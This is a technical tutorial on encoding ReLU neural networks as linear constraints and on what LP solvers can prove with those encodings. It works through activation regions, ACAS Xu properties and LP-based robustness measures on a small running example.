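# Encoding ReLU networks as linear constraints, and what solvers can prove with the encodings

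## ReLU networks, linear constraints and the question put to a solver

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Testing cannot prove this when the inputs are real numbers, because even a tiny range contains infinitely many of them. For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common family, the proof can be a calculation with linear equations and inequalities. Operations research has had software for such calculations for decades.

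### A network, layer by layer

A feed-forward network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers in stages, which are its layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a fixed constant, its bias. The result is the unit's pre-activation, s. The unit then applies an activation function to s and passes the outcome, z, to the next layer. If W(k) collects the weights of layer k and b(k) its biases, then a ReLU layer computes

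s(k) = W(k) · z(k−1) + b(k), z(k) = max(0, s(k)),

where z(0) is the input and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The last layer usually leaves out the maximum and outputs its weighted sums as they are. The layers before it are hidden layers. Training chooses the weights and biases; verification starts afterwards and treats them as constants.

A ReLU is active when s ≥ 0, and then z = s. It is inactive when s ≤ 0, and then z = 0. (Both cases include s = 0 and give the same z.) Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, call this the most commonly used activation function. They also point out that without an activation function, any number of layers collapses into a single weighted sum plus a constant. The kink at zero therefore lets the network compute other functions, and it is also the only reason the network can't be written as a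 system of linear equations.

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, one hidden layer with two ReLUs, and one output y:

- s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2
- z1 = max(0, s1) and z2 = max(0, s2)
- y = z1 + z2

At x1 = 0.5, x2 = −0.25, the pre-activations are 0.25 and 0.75, so both units are active and y = 1. Swapping the two inputs changes s2 to −0.75, so the second unit outputs zero and y drops to 0.25.

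### Half-spaces, polyhedra and linear programs

A linear inequality requires a weighted sum of variables to be at most, or at least, some constant. With two variables its boundary is a straight line and its solutions are all the points on one side. With more variables the boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane, and the solutions form a half-space. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes ReLUs in just these terms: each unit divides the input space into a half where it outputs zero and a half where it outputs its weighted sum. In the small network the first unit's boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 0. (For units in deeper layers the boundary can bend, since their inputs have already been through other ReLUs.)

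The points that satisfy several linear inequalities are those that lie in all of the corresponding half-spaces. They form a convex polyhedron, where "convex" means that the straight segment between any two points in the set stays inside it. For example, the square in which x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1 is a polyhedron defined by four inequalities. A linear equation can also be used as a constraint, because it can be written as two opposite inequalities.

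A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function over a polyhedron. For example, if a and b are non-negative, with a ≤ 3 and a + b ≤ 4, the maximum of 3a + 2b is 11, at the corner a = 3, b = 1. Adding the constraint a + b ≥ 5 makes the problem infeasible, because no pair of numbers satisfies both it and a + b ≤ 4. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for LPs, first finds a point that satisfies all the constraints or establishes that none exists. If it finds one, it then looks for the best such point, but verification often needs only the first phase.

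### The verification query

The property to prove is a statement about every input, but a solver searches for one assignment of values, so the solver is given the property's negation. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) defines a verification query as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩: a network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output, where Q is the opposite of what the user wants. The solver looks for an input that satisfies P and whose output satisfies Q. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample and the property is false. If the constraints are infeasible, no counterexample exists and the property is proved. Much of the literature calls the first outcome SAT (satisfiable) and the second UNSAT (unsatisfiable).

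The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example. The function is f(x) = x, the input lies within 0.1 of 1, and the claim is that the output is at least 1. The query is whether any input in that range gives an output below 1. The input x = 0.99 does, so the claim is false.

For the small network above, let both inputs range over [−1, 1] and let the property be y ≤ 2.5. This is the running example. Its query has one variable for each input, each pre-activation, each unit's output and the final output, seven in all:

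- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 (the input set)
- s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2 (the weighted sums)
- z1 = max(0, s1) and z2 = max(0, s2) (the ReLUs)
- y = z1 + z2 (the output)
- y ≥ 2.5 (the negated property)

The exact negation is y > 2.5, but LP solvers generally work with inequalities that include their boundary. One workaround is to add a small margin. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) checks the bound y ≤ 1 on a two-ReLU network by testing whether y ≥ 1.1 is feasible, so infeasibility alone does not rule out outputs between 1 and 1.1. The constraint y ≥ 2.5 is instead slightly too broad, because it includes y = 2.5, which does not violate the property. If it is infeasible, then y stays below 2.5, which is slightly more than the property requires.

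The true maximum of y on the square is 2, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5 and the correct answer to the query is "infeasible". Later sections apply each method to this same query and show the result.

The question can also be posed as an optimisation problem. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) measures the margin by which an output satisfies the property, here 2.5 − y, and minimises it over the input set. The property holds exactly when the minimum is not negative. A verifier does not need to find the minimum, since proving that y never exceeds 2.3, for example, is enough.

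Without the two lines that contain a maximum, the query would be a linear program. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that the same is true of ReLU networks in general, and that including these lines makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue for NP-hardness by encoding 3-SAT, a classic hard logic problem, in ReLUs. Suppose q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can check a clause of the form "q1 or q2 or q3". The network has one such ReLU for each clause and adds up the results, and the query is whether the total can equal the number of clauses. Additional units have to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on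 all networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be far easier to verify.

### Robustness of a classifier

The standard property in the field is that a classifier's label stays the same under small changes to its input. A classifier has one output score per class, and the highest score usually decides the label. Small changes can flip the label, and an adversary can search for them. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every x′ whose L∞ distance from x is at most δ, meaning that no coordinate changes by more than δ. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) still describes this kind of label preservation as the usual property of interest in classification.

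L∞ suits linear constraints well. The inputs within distance δ of x form a box, with two inequalities per coordinate: x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ − δ and x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δ. An image of 784 pixels needs 1,568 of them. (Ordinary Euclidean distance would give a round ball, which no finite list of linear inequalities describes exactly.)

The negated property holds if any other class scores at least as high as the original label. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the format that this annual contest requires, in which the specification lists the other classes as alternatives joined by "or". With ten classes, this gives nine queries, each testing whether one other class can score at least as high as the original label. The network is robust at x if all nine are infeasible. The proof covers only that image and that δ, and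 it doesn't show that the original label was correct.

### The ACAS Xu networks

A different sort of property comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, too large for comfort in certified avionics, and explored neural networks that need less than 3 MB in its place. Katz and colleagues worked with an early prototype of 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has

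- five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft;
- six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total;
- five outputs, which score the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Here the lowest score wins.

Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which still leaves gaps between the tested points.

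The first of the study's ten properties has the same form as the running example. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone itself flies at 1,145 or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. The negation is one inequality on one output. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) assumes this form, y > c, throughout. Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in. Its negation is that this score is no higher than any of the other four. These four inequalities must hold together, so they still form a single query. But if the property requires that "strong right" has the lowest score, the negation is a list of alternatives, as with robustness.

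In 2017 the Reluplex solver proved the first property for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours altogether, and timed out on the other four. It also found violations, including an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain that network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the team judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample refutes the property as written, but people still have to judge whether the network or the property is at fault.

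These networks are no longer much of a challenge. The 2026 competition used 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. All three ran on machines with a graphics processor, so some of the gain since 2017 may well come from hardware.

### Sound, complete, and three kinds of encoding

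A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. These definitions vary between papers. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, while *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses "complete" for roughly that requirement.

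A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. A program that reports proofs it has not established is more dangerous. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, estimates a network's output range from samples and a numerical search, then reports a proof if the estimated range contains no violation. These verdicts are unsound, according to the tool's own description. Because a wrong answer does more harm than "unknown", the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

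Whether a solver's verdict can be trusted depends first on how the constraints relate to the network. The solutions of an exact encoding are precisely the network's input-output behaviours. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes this set as a union of polyhedra, one for each way of declaring every unit active or inactive. This precision makes the problem harder to solve, because the number of combinations can double with each unit.

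A restriction allows only some of the network's behaviours. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a unit's pre-activation can fall only slightly below zero, so the encoding raises its lower limit to zero and treats the unit as always active. Any behaviour the solver then finds is a real behaviour of the network, but the solver may miss a counterexample in which the pre-activation is below zero.

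A relaxation admits all of the network's behaviours and some that the network does not have, such as s1 = −1 with z1 = 0.5. If this larger set contains no violation, the network has none. A violation in the larger set may be one that the network cannot produce, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls a spurious counterexample. In the running example, any solution with y ≥ 2.5 would be spurious because the network never outputs more than 2.

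| Encoding | If the query is infeasible | If the query has a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The property is proved | The solution is a counterexample |
| Restriction | No conclusion about the whole input set | The solution is a counterexample |
| Relaxation | The property is proved | The solution may be spurious |

The outcome in the last cell is still useful, because every solution contains values for the inputs, and running the real network on them takes very little computation. If the output breaks the property, the counterexample is genuine, whatever encoding produced it. Otherwise the question stays open, and the solver needs a tighter relaxation or a smaller piece of the problem.

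## How one activation pattern turns a network into linear constraints

Two lines keep the running example from being a linear program, and both contain a maximum. Each maximum stands for a choice between two linear cases. If a unit has pre-activation s and output z, then z = max(0, s) means exactly

(s ≤ 0 and z = 0) or (s ≥ 0 and z = s).

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) starts from this either-or form, called a disjunction. Each half consists of one linear inequality and one linear equation. A linear program can't express the "or" directly, because all of its constraints must hold at once.

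An activation pattern is a list with one entry per ReLU, 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Fixing the pattern selects one half of every disjunction, so only linear constraints remain. The inputs for which these constraints have a solution form the pattern's activation region. The constraints of a single pattern are a restriction, because they exclude behaviours with other patterns.

### Keeping a variable for every unit

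The simplest way to write the result is to take the query and replace each maximum with the chosen half. In the running example, with the first unit active and the second inactive, this gives

- s1 = x1 + x2 and s2 = x1 − x2
- s1 ≥ 0 and z1 = s1
- s2 ≤ 0 and z2 = 0
- y = z1 + z2

together with the bounds on the inputs and the negated property. Call this the layered form. It works the same way at any depth, because each layer's constraints involve only that layer and the one before it. Huchette and colleagues count two linear constraints per unit. They do without a separate variable for s; with one, as here, there is also the equation that defines it.

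An assignment of values satisfies the exact constraints if and only if it satisfies the constraints of at least one pattern, as Gokavarapu argues. In any solution of the exact constraints, every unit satisfies at least one half of its disjunction, and choosing a satisfied half for each unit gives a pattern whose constraints the solution satisfies. Conversely, the constraints of any pattern force z = max(0, s) at every unit.

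### Eliminating everything but the input

In the layered form, an equation defines each internal variable in terms of earlier ones, so substitution can remove them all. Matrices keep the bookkeeping short. Let D(k) be the square matrix with the pattern's entries for layer k on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying s(k) by D(k) leaves the active entries alone and sets the inactive ones to zero, which is what the layer does under this pattern. D(k) is known as a mask. For a network with two hidden layers, substitution gives

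- s(1) = W(1)x + b(1)
- z(1) = D(1)s(1) = D(1)W(1)x + D(1)b(1)
- s(2) = W(2)z(1) + b(2) = W(2)D(1)W(1)x + W(2)D(1)b(1) + b(2)
- z(2) = D(2)s(2)
- y = W(3)z(2) + b(3)

and therefore y = Ax + c, where

A = W(3)D(2)W(2)D(1)W(1) and c = W(3)D(2)(W(2)D(1)b(1) + b(2)) + b(3).

A function of this kind, a weighted sum plus a constant, is affine. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, derive it for any depth by adding one layer at a time. (The general formula in the survey by Huchette and colleagues has a mask on the last layer too, since their notation puts an activation function there as well.)

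With the equations gone, the sign conditions remain. Each hidden unit needs s ≥ 0 if the pattern makes it active and s ≤ 0 if not. Because the formulas above express each s as an affine function of x, each condition is a linear inequality on the input. The input-only form therefore has one inequality per hidden unit. The output layer adds none because it has no ReLUs.

A small network from Huchette and colleagues shows how the inequalities of a deeper layer depend on the pattern. It has two inputs, units α and β in its first layer and units γ and δ in its second:

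- sα = 2.3x1 − 1.9x2 + 1.5 and sβ = −0.9x1 − 0.7x2 + 5
- sγ = 0.4zα − 3.1zβ + 4 and sδ = −0.6zα − 1.6zβ + 5

If α and β are both active, substitution gives sγ = 3.71x1 + 1.41x2 − 10.9. If only β is active, the α term drops out and sγ = 2.79x1 + 2.17x2 − 11.5. The boundary of γ therefore has a different slope on each side of the line sα = 0. Boundaries in deeper layers can bend in this way. The two pieces meet at the line because their formulas differ by 0.4sα, which is zero there.

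Gokavarapu and the survey both justify reducing the constraints on all variables to constraints on the input alone by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a general method for removing variables from systems of inequalities. The method can produce a great many new inequalities, but that doesn't happen here because every variable to be removed has its own equation.

### Which form to give the solver

The input-only form is much smaller for networks with few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 units each. Its layered form has 610 variables if s and z are separate, and the weighted sums contain 13,000 weights. In the input-only form, the five inputs are the only variables. The 300 inequalities have five coefficients each, and the formulas for the five outputs add 25, for a total of 1,525 coefficients.

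For images, the layered form can be easier to solve than the substituted form, even though it is a larger system. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its inputs from a small patch. With a 3 × 3 filter and a single channel, each weighted sum has nine terms at any depth, and the layered form keeps these short sums. After substitution, a unit in the second layer depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels and a unit in the third on 7 × 7, so their inequalities have 25 and 49 coefficients. After enough layers, a unit's inequality involves the whole image. LP solvers benefit a lot from sparsity, meaning constraints in which most coefficients are zero.

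Numerical errors enter the two forms at different points, and neither form is safer in general. The entries of A are sums of products of weights from every layer, so computing them in floating-point arithmetic adds a little error at each multiplication. In a deep network, some entries may also be many orders of magnitude larger than others, which is bad for LP solvers. The layered form passes the trained weights to the solver unchanged, but solvers accept small violations of each constraint, and later weights can amplify an error tolerated in an early equation.

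*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) gets the coefficients without the matrix products. It obtains each inequality from the value and derivatives of s at a known input, and calculates the derivatives for all units with a batch of ordinary forward passes. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of input values. ACAS Xu therefore needs few passes, but a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 input values. For images of that size, the paper uses a random subset of coordinates, which is good enough for its training objective but not for a proof.

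### Why the region is convex and the network affine on it

The derivation above is incomplete because the formula for s(2) assumes that D(1) describes what the first layer does, which is false for most inputs. We still have to prove that the inequalities exclude exactly those inputs.

The first layer's pre-activations are affine in x everywhere, so its inequalities constrain their true signs. If an input satisfies these inequalities, its first-layer units are in the chosen states, so D(1) gives the correct z(1) and the formula for s(2) is correct at that input. The second layer's inequalities then constrain the true signs of s(2), and the same reasoning continues up to the output. So an input that satisfies every inequality has the chosen pattern, and the network's output there is Ax + c. Conversely, an input with the chosen pattern has the right sign at every unit, so it satisfies every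 inequality. The activation region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit, and the network is affine there.

The inputs that satisfy all of a pattern's inequalities form a convex region. If p and q are in the region, any point between them has the form λp + (1 − λ)q with λ between 0 and 1. For each inequality a·x + k ≥ 0, the left-hand side at that point equals λ(a·p + k) + (1 − λ)(a·q + k). Neither term is negative, so the point satisfies every inequality, and the whole segment from p to q stays in the region.

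Checking a few points can therefore establish the pattern for infinitely many. Lee and colleagues apply this to L1 balls, where the absolute changes to all coordinates add up to at most ε. Such a ball has two corners per coordinate, and if all the corners share a pattern, so does every point in the ball. For an image of 784 pixels, 1,568 runs of the network are enough to check this. The L∞ box used for robustness has 2^784 corners, which is far too many to check.

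### The four patterns of the running example

Two hidden units allow four activation patterns. The units' boundaries are the diagonals of the square, x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, which cut the square into four triangles that meet at the origin.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Inequalities | Corners of the triangle | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2x1 |
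| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x1 + x2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x1 − x2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 |

When both units are active, the mask changes nothing and y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1. When only the first unit is active, y = x1 + x2. The input (0.5, −0.25) from the first hand calculation lies in the right-hand triangle, where y = 2x1 gives the same result, 1. The rows no longer contain a maximum, so finding the largest y in any one triangle is a linear program.

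### Boundaries that belong to two patterns

The triangles overlap along their edges. On the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1), s2 = 0, so the second unit counts as both active and inactive. At the origin, all four patterns apply. Singla and Feizi avoid the overlap by requiring s < 0 for an inactive unit, which gives each input exactly one pattern. But then some regions lack part of their boundary, and strict inequalities are awkward for LP solvers. Huchette and colleagues allow the overlap so that every region is closed. Both halves of the disjunction give z = 0 when s = 0, so the two formulas for y agree wherever regions overlap. On the shared edge, for example, x1 = x2, so 2x1 equals x1 + x2.

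According to Gokavarapu, the polyhedra of two patterns share exactly the points where s = 0 for every unit whose state differs between the patterns. These points form a face of both polyhedra, meaning a part of the boundary where some inequalities hold with equality. In the running example, neighbouring triangles differ in one unit and share an edge, while opposite triangles differ in both units and share only the origin.

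Some activation patterns hold only on a boundary between regions. If the running example had a third unit with the same weights as the first, declaring one of the two active and the other inactive would require x1 + x2 to be both non-negative and non-positive. That leaves only the line x1 + x2 = 0. Huchette and colleagues don't count such flat sets as regions, since they lie entirely on the boundaries of other regions, and a verifier can skip them too.

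### Empty patterns and redundant inequalities

Many patterns have no inputs. In another example from the survey, three units on two inputs have the pre-activations 2.3x1 − 1.9x2 + 0.6, −0.9x1 − 0.7x2 + 4.8 and 3x2 − 5. The third is inactive only if x2 is at most 5/3. For such x2, the first is inactive only if x1 is at most about 1.1, and the second only if x1 is above 4, so no input makes all three inactive. The other seven patterns all occur, which is the most possible, because three straight lines can cut a plane into at most seven pieces.

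Depth rules out further patterns. In the network with units α, β, γ and δ, if α and β are both inactive, then sγ = 4 and sδ = 5, so γ and δ are active for every such input. If only α is active, sγ = 4 + 0.4zα, so γ cannot be inactive. If only β is active, γ is active only if zβ is at most about 1.29, and δ is inactive only if zβ is at least 3.125, so γ cannot be active while δ is inactive. Checking all 16 patterns this way leaves ten. A small input set can reduce the number further. If x1 in the running example ranged only over [0.5, 1] and x2 over [−0.25, 0.25], both units would be active for every input, and one pattern would cover the whole set.

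Even for a pattern that does occur, many of the inequalities may be redundant, meaning that the others already imply them. When α and β are both inactive, the inequality for γ is 4 ≥ 0. In the running example, the top triangle has two inequalities from the units and four from the square, but x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 1 are enough to define it. Singla and Feizi describe one face per hidden unit in a network with one hidden layer, but that is an upper limit. Huchette and colleagues cite experiments by Fan and co-workers in which regions tended to have few facets (faces of the highest dimension).

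*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* describes a standard test for redundancy. The test removes one inequality, written as a·x ≤ k, and maximises a·x over the remaining ones. If the maximum is no more than k, the removed inequality is redundant. For example, without x1 ≤ 1, the maximum of x1 in the top triangle is still 1, at the corner (1, 1), so that inequality can be dropped. Inequalities have to be removed one at a time, because two identical ones make each other redundant and dropping both would change the region. The test requires solving one linear program per inequality, so removing the redundant ones isn't always worth it.

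Flipping an entry of a pattern gives an adjacent region only if that entry's inequality forms a facet of the current region. The same paper states that flipping any entry works, but flipping γ in the case above turns 4 ≥ 0 into 4 ≤ 0, so the new pattern's region is empty.

### Neighbouring regions with the same formula

Two adjacent regions may have different patterns but the same affine function. In the four-unit network, this happens when γ and δ are both inactive. The second layer then outputs zeros, so any output computed from it is constant whether or not α is active. The regions on either side of sα = 0 still count as two.

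Papers use different names for these sets. Huchette and colleagues define a "linear region" by which units are active, which is called an activation region here. Lee and colleagues define "linear region" the same way, and use "complete linear region" for the largest connected set on which the network's derivatives stay the same. A complete linear region can contain several activation regions.

Merging such regions would leave fewer of them, but the merged set need not be convex. Suppose one input has sα = −2 and sβ = 3.2, and another has sα = 2 and sβ = 2.4. Both γ and δ are inactive at each input. At their midpoint, sα = 0 and sβ = 2.8, so sδ = 5 − 1.6 × 2.8 = 0.52 and δ is active. The merged set therefore contains both inputs but not their midpoint, and no single system of linear inequalities can describe it. Activation regions are smaller than necessary, but they are always convex, and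 their inequalities follow directly from the pattern.

### Which layers fit exactly

The derivation needs two things from a network. Its layers must compute weighted sums, and its activation functions must consist of finitely many linear pieces, each on a set that linear inequalities can describe. Quite a few common layers qualify:

- **Convolution** is a weighted sum in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat from one position to the next.
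- **Residual links** add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. In the layered form this is one more term in an equation. Huchette and colleagues point out that extra units could also pass the value along, layer by layer.
- **Leaky ReLU** outputs εs instead of 0 when s is negative, for a small fixed ε. The mask has ε where it would have had 0, and nothing else changes.
- **Max pooling** outputs the largest of several values, so the pattern has to record which one is largest. For a window of four values with the first one largest, the constraints are z = u1, u1 ≥ u2, u1 ≥ u3 and u1 ≥ u4. There are four cases per window where a ReLU has two.

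Lee and colleagues include recurrent networks, which feed a layer's output back into earlier layers, among piecewise linear networks, while the survey notes that a feed-forward network may not be able to emulate feedback. Both are right, because the answer depends on whether the length of the input sequences is fixed. If it is, one can write out a copy of the network for each step, and the copies form an ordinary feed-forward network. If the length has no limit, there is no finite list of constraints.

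A step function that outputs 0 at or below a threshold and 1 above it has two linear pieces, with a jump between them. If the constraints for both pieces include the threshold, they allow either output there, although the network outputs only 0. This makes the encoding slightly too broad. ReLUs don't have this problem because their two pieces give the same output where they meet.

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), is curved everywhere, so no finite set of linear pieces reproduces it. The same is true of softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. When softmax is the last layer of a classifier, a verifier can drop it and compare the scores directly because, as Huchette and colleagues note, softmax preserves their order. Inside one activation region, the inputs assigned to class i are those with yᵢ ≥ yⱼ for every other class j,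 and these inequalities are also linear.

In a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, the attention layers use softmax in the middle of the network, where a verifier can't drop it. The softmax outputs multiply other quantities computed from the same input, and the scores that go into softmax are themselves products of two such quantities. Replacing softmax with a piecewise linear function would leave these products, which stay nonlinear even when the activation pattern is fixed. The feed-forward parts of a transformer can still be encoded exactly if they use ReLUs, but the attention layers need an approximation or a relaxation.

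## What a linear program proves inside a single region

An activation region is a polyhedron on which the network is affine, so an LP solver can find the exact minimum and maximum of the output there. In the right-hand triangle of the running example, both units are active and y = 2x1. One LP gives a maximum of 2, reached all along the edge x1 = 1, and a second gives a minimum of 0, reached at the origin.

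The verification query takes only one LP. The constraint y ≥ 2.5 requires x1 ≥ 1.25, but the input set requires x1 ≤ 1, so the LP is infeasible and the property holds on this triangle, which covers a quarter of the square. The LP proves nothing about the rest of the square. If it had been feasible, any solution would have refuted the property for the whole square.

A robustness query needs one such LP per region for each competing class.

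### The nearest violation

An LP can also find the violation closest to a given input, the seed. The L∞ distance from a seed x to a candidate x′ is the largest of the absolute differences |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, which is not a linear function. The standard remedy is to add a variable t and minimise it subject to

x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t and xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ t for every coordinate i.

These constraints force t to be at least as large as every absolute difference, so minimising t makes it equal to the largest one. This takes one extra variable and as many inequalities as a box of fixed size. L1 distance needs a separate variable for each coordinate, and the LP minimises their sum. Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic, so the problem is no longer an LP, but it is still convex inside one region. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) uses a quadratic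 programming solver for it.

Suppose the seed is (0.5, −0.25), where y = 1, and we want the nearest input with y ≥ 1.5. In the seed's triangle, y ≥ 1.5 requires x1 ≥ 0.75. The LP's minimum is t = 0.25, reached at x1 = 0.75 with any x2 between −0.5 and 0.

### Measuring robustness with one region per image

This use of linear programming comes from Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They wanted a measure of robustness that did not depend on a particular attack, meaning a procedure that searches for small changes that flip the label. Their basic quantity is the L∞ distance from an image to the nearest input with a different label. Over a test set they report two statistics:

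- the adversarial frequency, which is the share of images for which this distance is at most some threshold ε;
- the adversarial severity, which is the average distance among those images. A smaller value is worse.

The exact distance requires a search over all activation patterns, so they search only the pattern of the seed. They run the network on the image, note the sign of each pre-activation, and keep the half of each disjunction that the seed satisfies. They call the result a convex restriction and describe it as, in some sense, the opposite of a convex relaxation. If s* is a unit's pre-activation at the seed, the correct constraints are

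- s ≤ 0 and z = 0, if s* ≤ 0;
- s ≥ 0 and z = s, if s* > 0.

The displayed formula in the paper swaps the two equations, pairing s ≤ 0 with z = s, and s ≥ 0 with z = 0. This is presumably a slip, since the disjunction just above it is correct. But anyone who copied the formula would encode a different function, which in the running example gives the seed (0.5, −0.25) the output 0 instead of 1. Checking that the seed's own values satisfy every constraint is a good safeguard when writing such an encoding.

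The search was limited to the seed's region because of a hypothesis, popular at the time, that adversarial examples exist because networks behave so linearly. If the hypothesis is right, that region is a promising place to look, though the nearest adversarial example could still lie outside it.

The LP has one inequality per hidden unit, and most of them have no effect on the solution. In a two-dimensional illustration with eight hidden units, six of the half-spaces contain the whole region. So Bastani and colleagues start with only the equations, solve the LP, add the inequalities that the solution violates, and solve again. Leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum, so a solution that satisfies all of them is also optimal for the full problem. This method reduced the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

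The experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST handwritten digits, with a threshold of 20 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. The LP found an adversarial frequency of 7.15%. An earlier attack, which uses the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS to minimise a combination of classification loss and size of change, found 1.32%. A faster attack, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, found one adversarial example in 10,000 test images.

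On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a 23-layer network had a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of just 2.82 pixel levels. Testing each image took 10 to 15 seconds.

They also continued training LeNet on adversarial examples. Two rounds with examples from L-BFGS mostly improved robustness to L-BFGS itself, lowering the frequency measured with L-BFGS from 1.32% to 0.99%, while the frequency measured with the LP was still 6.97%. Two rounds with examples from the LP lowered the LP figure to 5.03% and the L-BFGS figure to 1.12%.

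### Why these distances cannot certify robustness

The LP's distance is only an upper bound on the true distance, because the nearest adversarial example may lie in another region or have a label other than the one Bastani and colleagues target, which is the class with the second-highest score. Singla and Feizi therefore group the method with attacks.

The measured frequencies are therefore lower bounds. At least 7.15% of the test images have an adversarial example within 20 pixel levels if pixels may take fractional values. Rounding a solution to whole pixel levels often made it harmless, so for the training examples the LP required the new label to win by a margin of 3. The LP proves nothing about robustness for the other 92.85% of test images. The comparison with L-BFGS is fair in this respect, because both methods can only miss adversarial examples, so the one that finds more is closer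 to the true frequency.

Solving the problem in every region and taking the smallest distance would give the exact answer. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack* calls this infeasible because there are far too many regions, and picks further regions at random instead. An earlier version of the attack, from *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018), found closer adversarial examples than the leading attack of the time in 17 of 18 experiments. The next section covers systematic ways to move between regions.

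### The distance to the nearest face

A bound in the opposite direction is even easier to compute. As long as an input stays in the seed's region, no unit changes state, so the network remains the affine function we already know. We therefore compute how far the input can move from the seed in any direction before some pre-activation reaches zero.

Inside the region, each pre-activation has the form s = g·x + k, where g is its gradient. If no coordinate changes by more than r, then s changes by at most r(|g1| + |g2| + …), so s cannot reach zero until r is at least

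|s| / (|g1| + |g2| + …).

Moving every coordinate by this amount, each in the direction that brings s closer to zero, reaches the boundary exactly. The denominator is the L1 norm of g. For other distances, only the denominator changes, to the dual norm of g. L1 and L∞ are dual to each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves the general version.

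The smallest of these distances over all hidden units is the distance to the nearest face of the region. Redundant inequalities can be left in. Their hyperplanes do not cut into the region, so a path from the seed to one of them reaches a true face before or when it reaches that hyperplane. A unit with g = 0 has no boundary and can be skipped. The formula also works for L∞ boxes without testing their corners. Once the gradients are known, each unit needs only one division.

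A ball of this radius lies inside the region, but it may still contain a violation. The same formula gives the distance to the decision boundary if s is the margin between the two scores and g is the gradient of that margin. The smaller of the two distances is a certified radius, within which the label cannot change. Singla and Feizi call this the simplex certificate and derive it for Euclidean distance.

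If the decision boundary is no farther away than the nearest face, the certified radius is also the exact distance to the nearest violation. The closest point on the boundary is then inside the region, so it is a real violation, and any closer violation would have to be in a ball where the affine formula rules it out. (This assumes that the closest point is a permitted input, for example an image with no pixel value below zero. If it isn't, the radius is still a valid lower bound.)

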